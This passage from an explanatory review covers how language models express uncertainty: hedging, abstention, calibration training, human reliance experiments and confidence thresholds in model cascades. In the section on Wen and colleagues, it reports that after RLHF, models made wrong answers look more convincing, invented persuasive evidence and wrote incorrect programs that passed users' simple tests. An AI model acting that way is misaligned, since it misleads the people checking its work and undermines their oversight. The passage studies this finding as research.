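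A model could fail in this way because it has poor information about its own uncertainty or because it is bad at expressing that uncertainty in words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the second possibility by supplying the numbers. They gave nine models 100 samples each from a probability distribution, presented as a prediction about something like a flood or cancer. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

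GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for choosing stronger likelihood phrases when the probability was higher, and it chose the same phrase every time it received the same input. It scored only 0.37 on certainty, and no other model scored above 0.40. All nine models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however certain the prediction was. The scores did not improve when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues put the summary figures directly into the prompt, so the difficulty was in choosing words rather than in arithmetic. The low scores depend partly on the definition of certainty, though, and GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the standard was the variance of the distribution.

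In reasoning models, how closely wording tracks confidence depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence. Gani and colleagues compared how sure a chain of thought sounded with several estimates of the model's confidence. The rank correlation was 0.63 when the estimate came from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when it came from resampling steps of the chain and checking whether they agreed. The wording was less decisive on harder questions, but it changed much less than accuracy did. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters got 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems right and 6% of a set of expert-level questions, while the average decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

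Prompts that asked these models to express their uncertainty made their answers more accurate but left faithfulness about the same. All these scores are for the chain of thought, which many chatbots show only as a summary or not at all, and the final answer could score higher or lower.

### Hedging every answer

A developer could make a chatbot sound less sure by adding "I think" to everything it writes. The phrase wouldn't help people tell which answers are wrong, but it could still change what they do.

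With the leaflet writer's earlier list, her loss was 2.0 per date if she accepted every date and 1.0 if she checked every date. A hedge on every date would therefore halve her loss if it made her check them all. If the loss from each check were three times as large, the same hedge would raise her loss from 2.0 to 3.0 per date.

She would also have to keep taking the hedge seriously. The Japanese results suggest that readers discount phrases they see all the time, so people who use a chatbot that hedges everything could start to discount its hedges.

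Average faithfulness scores can hide this problem. A model that worded every answer as a fifty-fifty guess would score 0.75 on the measure by Yona and colleagues, because confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. That is higher than any model scored in their tests. A good score means the wording is close to the model's confidence on average, but the hedges may still be useless for deciding which dates to check. AUROC doesn't have this weakness, since a constant hedge gets 0.5.

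### Declining to answer

A model can also say that it doesn't know. For the leaflet writer, this would be as good as an accurate signal if the chatbot declined to give all the dates below her 90% cutoff and no others, because she would check those in the archive and accept the rest. If the chatbot's cutoff differed from hers, she would be worse off than with a hedged answer, which at least gives her a year to start from.

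Most training and testing discourages such replies because, as Damani and colleagues point out, rewarding only right answers does not penalize guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time. On a test that counts only right answers, the first scores 60 and the second about 70, although the second also gives about 30 wrong answers.

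Kalai and colleagues made this argument about the field's standard tests in a 2025 paper called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that tests should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with no points for declining. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns an average of

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

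which is positive only when p is above 90%. This is the leaflet writer's own cutoff, so a model that did well on such a test would decline just the questions she ought to check. With a different balance of costs, she would need a different threshold.

Models trained to reason attempt many more questions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions that related models left unanswered. Their accuracy figures cover only the questions that all the models in a family attempted.

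| Family | Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| | Fine-tuned on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% |
| | With reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| | Fine-tuned on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% |
| | With reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| | R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

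Tu and colleagues present this as a harmful effect of RLVR, but in both Qwen families nearly all of the drop appears in the model with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, which left few unanswered questions for reinforcement learning to remove. DeepSeek-R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning, so the last comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

The Qwen models did not become more accurate on the shared questions. If they did no better on the questions they had previously left unanswered, about nine in ten of the 14B model's new answers were wrong, and only the wording of those answers could have warned a user. R1 was both more accurate and better calibrated than V3, so a model that attempts more questions does not necessarily give less reliable answers. The count of unanswered questions includes any reply from which the researchers' program could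 not extract an answer, so some of these replies may not have been admissions of ignorance.

### Training with metacognitive feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train faithful hedging using a version of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The method, RLMF, first teaches a model to put a confidence score after each sentence. A second model then rewrites the reply, replacing the scores with suitable hedges. A company could change the style of the hedges without repeating the reinforcement learning.

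The training samples a group of replies to each question, as GRPO does. The main reward is for scores that match the model's consistency across sampled replies, and smaller parts of the reward cover accuracy, calibration and format. The model also predicts what share of its scores will turn out to match. If F is the true share and P is the prediction, the quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

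When a reply's reward for faithfulness is above the group average, the algorithm multiplies its advantage on that part of the reward by 1 + Z. Suppose two replies are each 0.20 above the average and 80% of the scores in each are faithful. If the model predicted 80% for the first, Z is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.40. If it predicted 20% for the second, Z is 0.64 and the advantage rises to 0.33. Replies below the average get no adjustment, so a good prediction can't make up for an unfaithful reply.

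Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA. Half were questions on which the model had rated its own hedging as most faithful, and half were those with the lowest ratings. They tested the results on ten datasets, using a version of the earlier score that averages only over the range of confidence a model actually shows.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
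|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| With RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| With RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. If a model's confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, a constant fifty-fifty hedge would score 0.75, so the scores of 0.82 to 0.84 require some tracking of confidence. Over a narrower range, a constant hedge would score higher than 0.75. PopQA provides stronger evidence, because the trained models' stated confidence stayed close to their consistency at both low and high levels,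 whereas the original models' stated confidence matched poorly at low levels.

The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was large for Qwen and moderate for Llama. Part of it may come from the multiplier, which gives faithfulness more weight overall, rather than from the model's predictions about itself. People preferred the rewritten replies to those of an earlier method about 96% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. Those ratings don't measure whether readers would catch more errors.

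RLMF is also limited by the consistency it learns from. A model can earn the main reward by accurately describing the spread of its answers, but it could also earn it by narrowing that spread until unhedged statements became faithful. The Brier scores measure how well the models' consistency matched their accuracy. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLMF improved the score from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen but worsened it from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama. Llama's wording described its confidence better, but that confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right.

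## What people who defer believe, and whether experience corrects them

A sign of doubt can improve a decision only if it changes what the reader believes about the answer. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Many studies measure trust or agreement instead. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Both can change without people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

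The leaflet writer could accept the right number of dates but the wrong ones, and a study that counted only agreement would not detect this. How much people say they rely on an AI can also differ from how often they agree with it. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a confidence figure for each claim reported relying on the AI more than people who saw no figures, but they did not agree with it more often.

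Warnings can also lower trust without making people more confident about when to rely on a model. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either the usual short disclaimer or a set of cards about the risks of using language models for health questions. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not raise this confidence. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people with less understanding of language models trusted them more and were more confident about when to rely on them. The participants read prepared conversations and never had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment can't show whether the cards would have improved their decisions.

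### What the default text left out

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people learn about a model's uncertainty from reading its answers. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o on short trivia questions. In the main test, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They could not see the model's own confidence, which for multiple choice was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, and for trivia was the probability it gave to "true" when the researchers asked it whether its answer was true or false.

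Another 179 people read model explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence, to simulate accurately worded answers.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, default text | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
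| People, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, default text | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With the default text, people were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of that gap. All three models had been through post-training and their probabilities were still informative, which counts against the second premise as a claim about the models. But the default text did not convey this information, so for someone who sees only the text, the effect is much the same as if it were gone.

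The benefit of matched wording is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the boundaries between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than with the default text. Improvements were similar in a further test with 81 people that used a different way of rewording the explanations.

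People's overconfidence may also be partly due to the choice of questions, because the researchers included unusually many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o answered 63% of its questions in the experiment correctly, compared with 85% of the 5,000 from which they were drawn. Someone who knew GPT-4o's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions can't explain why people ranked the answers so poorly.

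People were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", but the long explanations did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Better beliefs did not improve people's answers. People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped people recognize doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to choose better ones.

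Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the default text sounds more confident than the model is. People may prefer detailed, convincing explanations, in which case RLHF would teach models to write them. Or a model that has written an answer may simply continue with text that fits it, which could happen without preference training. They did not test base models, so their experiment can't show which reason is right.

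### Learning to correct an overconfident AI

If a chatbot always sounds too sure, the leaflet writer might learn to discount its tone. Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn this kind of correction when an AI gives its confidence as a number. They gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, people watched colored dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They then judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each correct judgment earned them one cent.

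The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so watching the dots didn't help. The simulated AI was right half the time, so accepting or rejecting every answer would give 50% accuracy. People could do better only by learning what the confidence figures meant. Each person saw one of four kinds of confidence signal. The table gives the median confidence for right and wrong answers before rounding, and how accurately people judged the AI.

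| Signal | Confidence when right | When wrong | Best cutoff | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50% | 42% | 69% |

People working with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers but 92% of its right ones, so they had become more selective without distrusting the AI in general.

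The reversed signal was much harder to learn. It contained as much information as the others, but higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was no higher than 60%. In the group with the reversed signal, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

### A model of the learning

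Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 2 for 88% and about −2 for 12%. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability that the person gives to its answer, then

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c))

The number b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. With b = 0 and w = 1, the person takes every confidence figure at face value. A negative b corrects for overconfidence, and a negative w means the person trusts an answer less when the stated confidence is higher.

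After each trial, the person compares the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the expectation v. Both numbers then move in proportion to the surprise:

b changes by α_b · (g − v)

w changes by α_w · (g − v) · log(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w differ between people, and each also depends on whether the AI was right or wrong.

On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they would have given the AI's answer an 88% chance of being right when it stated 88%, and a 65% chance when it stated 50%. In the group with the overconfident AI, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. One wrong answer stated at 88% would therefore lower b to 0.20 and w to 0.60, and the person would give the next 88% answer an 80% chance of being right. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. With those values,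 a person would give an 88% answer a 98% chance of being right and a 50% answer a 13% chance.

The model predicted 75% of people's judgments. With the reversed signal, the model's w averaged −2.15 by the last trial for the learners and 0.01 for the non-learners, who had stopped responding to the figures but had not learned to read them in reverse. After a wrong answer, the rate for w was about 30 times as high for learners as for non-learners.

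### How far this carries over to real models

The four signals were far better than anything a language model offers. An ideal observer could have judged the AI with 97% accuracy, and the distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC above 0.99. Keeping the same kind of distributions and the same even split of right and wrong answers, but moving the two groups closer together, gives the best accuracy that anyone could reach with a weaker signal:

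| AUROC of the confidence | Best possible accuracy at judging the answers |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 77% |
| 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.60 | 57% |
| 0.50 | 50% |

By the end of the experiment, people with the overconfident AI were doing better than a perfect learner could with any of these. A weaker signal would probably also slow learning, because more of the confident answers would be wrong by chance and the feedback would be less consistent.

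The four conditions shifted or reversed the confidence figures but kept the same gap between the figures for right and wrong answers, so no group lost the information needed to tell the answers apart. The experiment therefore shows that people can undo rescaling, but not what happens when that information is lost.

If the chatbot gives every date with 99% confidence, log(c/(1 − c)) in the log-odds formula is the same every time, so v is also the same for any given b and w. This suggests that feedback could teach the leaflet writer only how accurate the dates are on average. In Li and Steyvers's earlier dot experiment, people with an uninformative AI ended up about as accurate as the AI.

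Real training could also scramble part of the order, for example by sharpening an unreliable answer more than a reliable one. The group with the reversed signal struggled, which suggests that people would find this hard to correct even with constant feedback.

### After a few confident mistakes

The meaning of a confidence figure stayed the same throughout Li and Steyvers's experiment, but the meaning of a chatbot's wording can change whenever the company updates the model. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the test with the AI agent Marvin, also built a game that shows what can happen after such a change. People played 50 rounds on the capitals of little-known countries, with feedback after every round. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

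Each version of the game had 25 new players. In the first, Marvin sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. Players learned to use the wording and made the right choice 97% of the time. In the second, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident language during the first 20 rounds, then used confident and hedged language accurately for the last 30. In the third, it hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds instead.

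| Early mistakes in wording | Right choices, misleading rounds | Right choices, later accurate rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five confident wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered fully after Marvin had been underconfident, but not after it had been overconfident. After its confident mistakes, they also used its hedges less well, relying on 9% of hedged answers compared with 3% in the earlier test without feedback, even though every hedged answer in this version was wrong. The researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so ordinary users might do worse in all three versions.

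These results fit with those of Li and Steyvers. Players learned from the early mistakes to be wary of Marvin's confident phrases, which was useful at the time but became wrong once Marvin's wording improved. People seem able to learn to correct for a stable distortion, but slower to stop correcting when the distortion ends.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found a similar effect when confidence was given as a number. People saw 60 made-up questions with a simulated AI's answers and confidence figures. Each time, they judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. Some groups saw ten normal questions, then a run of wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then normal questions until the end. The table gives averages for the questions up to question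 40 and for questions 41 to 60.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ → 6.8¢ | 92% → 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ → 6.4¢ | 87% → 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ → 5.9¢ | 84% → 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ → 5.3¢ | 86% → 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ → 5.5¢ | 80% → 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ → 5.8¢ | 72% → 84% |

Later in the game, people who had seen five or more mistakes got better at judging the answers but barely raised their bets. That caution cost them money, because someone whose judgments are right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for every extra cent bet. The group that saw five mistakes later earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.3 cents for the group that saw none.

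The effect on people's judgment is less certain than the effect on their bets. In a separate run with five confident mistakes, people judged correctly 78% of the time, rather than 86% to 90%. This AI's confidence was also normally a very good signal of whether it was right. The ranges for right and wrong answers overlapped only between 45% and 55% (an AUROC of about 0.96). The best possible strategy would judge about 91% of answers correctly, so the group that saw no confident mistakes had reached the limit.

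Confident mistakes on one subject also made people warier about another. In a version that mixed trivia and mathematics, with mistakes in only one of them, bets fell by 0.9 cents for that subject and by 0.5 cents for the other. If the leaflet writer caught the chatbot in a confident error about the town's railway, she might start checking its spelling advice too, even if that advice was reliable.

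Lower trust was a mistake in both experiments only because the researchers made the AI reliable again. If a chatbot kept giving wrong dates in a confident tone, the same wariness would help the leaflet writer avoid relying on them.

### Users who rarely find out

In all these experiments, people were shown the correct answer after every response, but most chatbot users have to look it up themselves. If one in five of the chatbot's dates is wrong and the leaflet writer checks one in twenty at random, she has a 1% chance of finding an error in each date. After 50 dates, she still has a 60% chance of having found none. She would need about 1,000 dates to get as much feedback as Li and Steyvers's participants got in about nine minutes.

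If she checked only the dates that looked doubtful, she would not discover the confident mistakes. A chatbot that states everything without hedging gives her little reason to check, so her trust could stay high because she never tests it.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 replies from real conversations that users wrote after an assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of the replies. In the rest, they carried on without visibly questioning it.

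These figures don't measure how many people deferred. Someone who checked an answer in an archive and then asked the next question would count as accepting it, while someone who typed "Are you sure?" would count as checking, although the reply would come from the same model. The records also leave out answers that users never replied to. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labeled as checking or disputing, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

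The answers also gave users little to check against. About 32% appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Users checked and disputed answers more often when the answers expressed uncertainty, and the link with checking was slightly stronger. People may have asked for support because the answer was hedged, or because hedged answers tended to follow harder questions.

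People's own accounts also suggest that feedback is inconsistent. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% didn't know. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one.

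Unchanged trust could mean that someone failed to learn or that they were already suitably careful, and the survey can't show which. Some people said they trusted a model fully when a mistake wouldn't matter and less when it would. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

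### The missing experiment

A direct test of the argument about sharpening would show people answers from a model before and after it was sharpened, and compare the decisions they make. The two sets of answers would be equally accurate and differ only in their signs of uncertainty, and people could check an answer at a cost. No published study seems to have done this, but three come close in different ways.

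Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed people answers from models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a two-choice question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. RLHF greatly changed people's judgments but barely changed how often the models were right.

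| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people approved | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. People didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF.

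RLHF removed some of the signs that a model's answer was wrong. Before RLHF, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that people wrote.

This is the best available evidence that post-training can make people worse at rejecting wrong answers. But it doesn't isolate sharpening, because the arguments and programs themselves changed, and the researchers didn't measure how concentrated the models' probabilities were. The "before" models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison covers only the RLHF stage. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far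 less often.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared base and post-trained models from three families, including nine exact pairs. The larger, post-trained models gave more right answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave many more plausible wrong answers. People asked to check the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. The researchers counted stray text as avoidance. People can easily see that a base model has failed if it rambles when asked for a city, but they may not notice when a post-trained model names the wrong one. The overall finding combines the effects of size and post-training, so it can't show how much post-training alone changed what people missed.

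Band, Li and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the reverse experiment in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". A reader then used each paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the bridge opened in 1887 and a 45% chance that it opened in 1878. A paragraph that led the reader to those probabilities would receive an average reward of −0.69, while a plain statement that led the reader to give 1887 a 99% chance would average −2.08.

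People's forecasts were much better calibrated with Band and colleagues' model than with versions trained for factual accuracy, although the answers were about equally accurate. Better calibration alone doesn't mean that people could pick out the wrong answers. Like the training by Jenane and colleagues, the method depends on a model whose answers still vary. In the first stage, Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs from the base model, had another model summarize them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared, and trained on the summaries.

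## Automated systems that decide when to trust an answer

A company that asks a language model thousands of questions can't have someone read every answer, so it may let software decide which ones to trust. Suppose the county archive runs an online service that answers questions about local dates. For each question, its software can publish the model's answer, withhold it, or pass the question to a stronger model or an archivist.

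### Accept, withhold or pass on

Selective prediction means answering some questions and abstaining on the rest. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the idea to work on optical character recognition in the 1950s. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and doubtful cases go to a stronger model or a person. Both kinds of system usually pass a case on if its confidence score is below a threshold. The score can come from token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, stated confidence, or a classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

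The best threshold depends on what happens to the cases passed on. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives it for a finished answer. Let q be the chance that the stronger model or person is right, γ the cost of passing a case on, and L the cost of a wrong answer. The system should pass the case on when the first answer's chance of being right is below

q − γ/L

For the leaflet writer, the archive is always right and a check is a tenth as bad as a wrong date, so her cutoff is 1 − 0.1, or 90%. If the archive were right only 95% of the time, the cutoff would fall to 85%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adds that an expert's reliability can change over time, so the right decision for the same question can change too.

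Researchers describe these systems by their coverage (the share of questions they answer) and their risk (the error rate among those answers). Comparing systems on only one of these measures is misleading. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

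### An old threshold on an updated model

The archive's software asks each question ten times and publishes the most common answer if at least eight of the ten agree. Half of the questions are like the earlier mill question, with two possible answers and a top answer at 70% probability. The other half are like the school question, with a top answer at 90%. These probabilities match the model's accuracy. The software publishes answers to 38% of the mill-type questions and 93% of the school-type ones.

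Then the developer releases an update that sharpens the model with a power of 4, so a probability of 70% becomes 96.7% and 90% becomes 99.98%. The top answers are no more accurate than before, but the software now accepts about 99.6% of the mill-type questions.

| Agreement required | Published before | Wrong among those | Published after | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 66% | 15.9% | 99.8% | 20.0% |
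| 9 of 10 | 44% | 13.4% | 98% | 19.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 19% | 11.5% | 86% | 18.4% |

If nobody changes the rule after the update, the archive publishes about 20 wrong dates per 100 questions, up from about 10. An engineer could look for a better threshold using questions with known answers, but even the strictest setting leaves 18.4% of the published dates wrong, because most questions now tie at full agreement and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. If the archive tolerated an error rate of at most 15%, it would have had two suitable settings before the update and none afterwards.

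Resetting the threshold works much better with a finer score. If the software used the exact probabilities, a threshold of 80% would have separated the two kinds of question before the update, and 98% would separate them afterwards. Using the labelled questions to reset the threshold would repair the rule completely, because the two kinds of question still get different scores.

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured how old thresholds fail. Their systems used a threshold to choose a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. As they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on one series of tasks, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of where it started. On a more varied series, the share fell by 33 points with the old thresholds. Setting a new threshold for each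 task using 200 labelled examples reduced this loss to 1.8 points.

A new threshold can restore the 90% just by letting more answers into each set, so that recovery is less reassuring than it looks. The experiment also used ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks, so it doesn't show what preference training or reinforcement learning would do. But it does show that an engineer who monitors only accuracy can miss a broken threshold. A threshold borrowed from another model can be just as bad. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a study of software that decides when to offer help, using another model's threshold lowered one model's F1 by 28 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

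*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that ties can also make a real system pass on a different share of cases than its designers chose. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which covers models that grade other models' output, recommends checking after an update whether the scores have collapsed, and then whether their order has changed, because the two faults need different fixes.

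### The price of abstaining

A threshold can make published answers more reliable, but when the signal is weak, it also holds back many right ones. In the earlier simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers, even though the model's confidence was well calibrated. If 750 of 1,000 answers were right, the system would publish about 360 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and hold back about 620, of which 390 would be right.

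The loss drops below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95. Yona and colleagues say this is far above anything reported for questions that depend on factual knowledge. They also found that most leading models tested on SimpleQA Verified, a factual test, rarely decline to answer and make many errors, while the more cautious models decline many questions they would have answered correctly.

If the archive passes the held-back cases to archivists, the right answers aren't lost, but 63% of the archivists' checks only confirm the model's answer. Sharpening that lowers the AUROC would lead to more of these unneeded checks, even if the archive found the best new threshold.

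### Which signals work for escalation

Passing cases to a stronger model improves accuracy for the same budget in many tests. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared cascades built from a pool of eight models with the best single model on the same budget. Two-model cascades were more accurate by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the confidence score used. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points. The scores came from token probabilities or from small predictors trained on known answers.

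Stated confidence has a mixed record. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used it in cascades that score educational assessments. The Claude cascade cut costs by 76% compared with always using the larger model. The Gemini cascade could not match its larger model's quality, because the smaller model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct.

A signal can also work well on one test and poorly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, this let Qwen-7B answer 46% of the questions with a 10% error rate. Scoring answers by the average log probability of their tokens let it answer only 1% of the questions at the same error rate. On TruthfulQA, adding up the log probabilities worked better than self-checking.

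Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, argue that many tests of escalation signals lack a basic control. They sampled ten answers per question from a small model and used semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers disagree in meaning, to predict the model's errors. On artificial arithmetic problems, the AUROC was 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. But the software could have obtained the same information from the question without calling any model, since a simple rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations scored 0.84 and 0.83.

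On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, semantic entropy scored 0.87, while a control based on each problem's difficulty scored only 0.65. The researchers estimated difficulty from the number of steps in the official solution, which a real system wouldn't have. Here, disagreement gave information about the model's answer beyond the difficulty of the question. Without the control, the signal looked equally good on both tests.

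A comparison with answer length similarly weakens a result in *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026). Keeping the half of GSM8K answers with the lowest token entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Selecting answers by length alone raised it to 96.0%.

Even a signal that predicts errors well may not predict whether escalation will help, since the stronger model may fail on the same questions. On GSM8K, the AUROC of 0.87 fell to 0.73 when Pishehvar and colleagues used entropy to predict which questions the small model would get wrong and the large one right. Both models were wrong on 43% of the problems. Bouchard gives a formula for the effect. With two models, the gain in accuracy over passing on the same share of cases at random, averaged over all possible shares, is

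a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs with which the first model's score predicts whether each model is right. Suppose the models are right 70% and 85% of the time, and A₁ is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the second model's errors, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects how hard the question is, A₂ might also be 0.8, and the gain would be 2.5 points.

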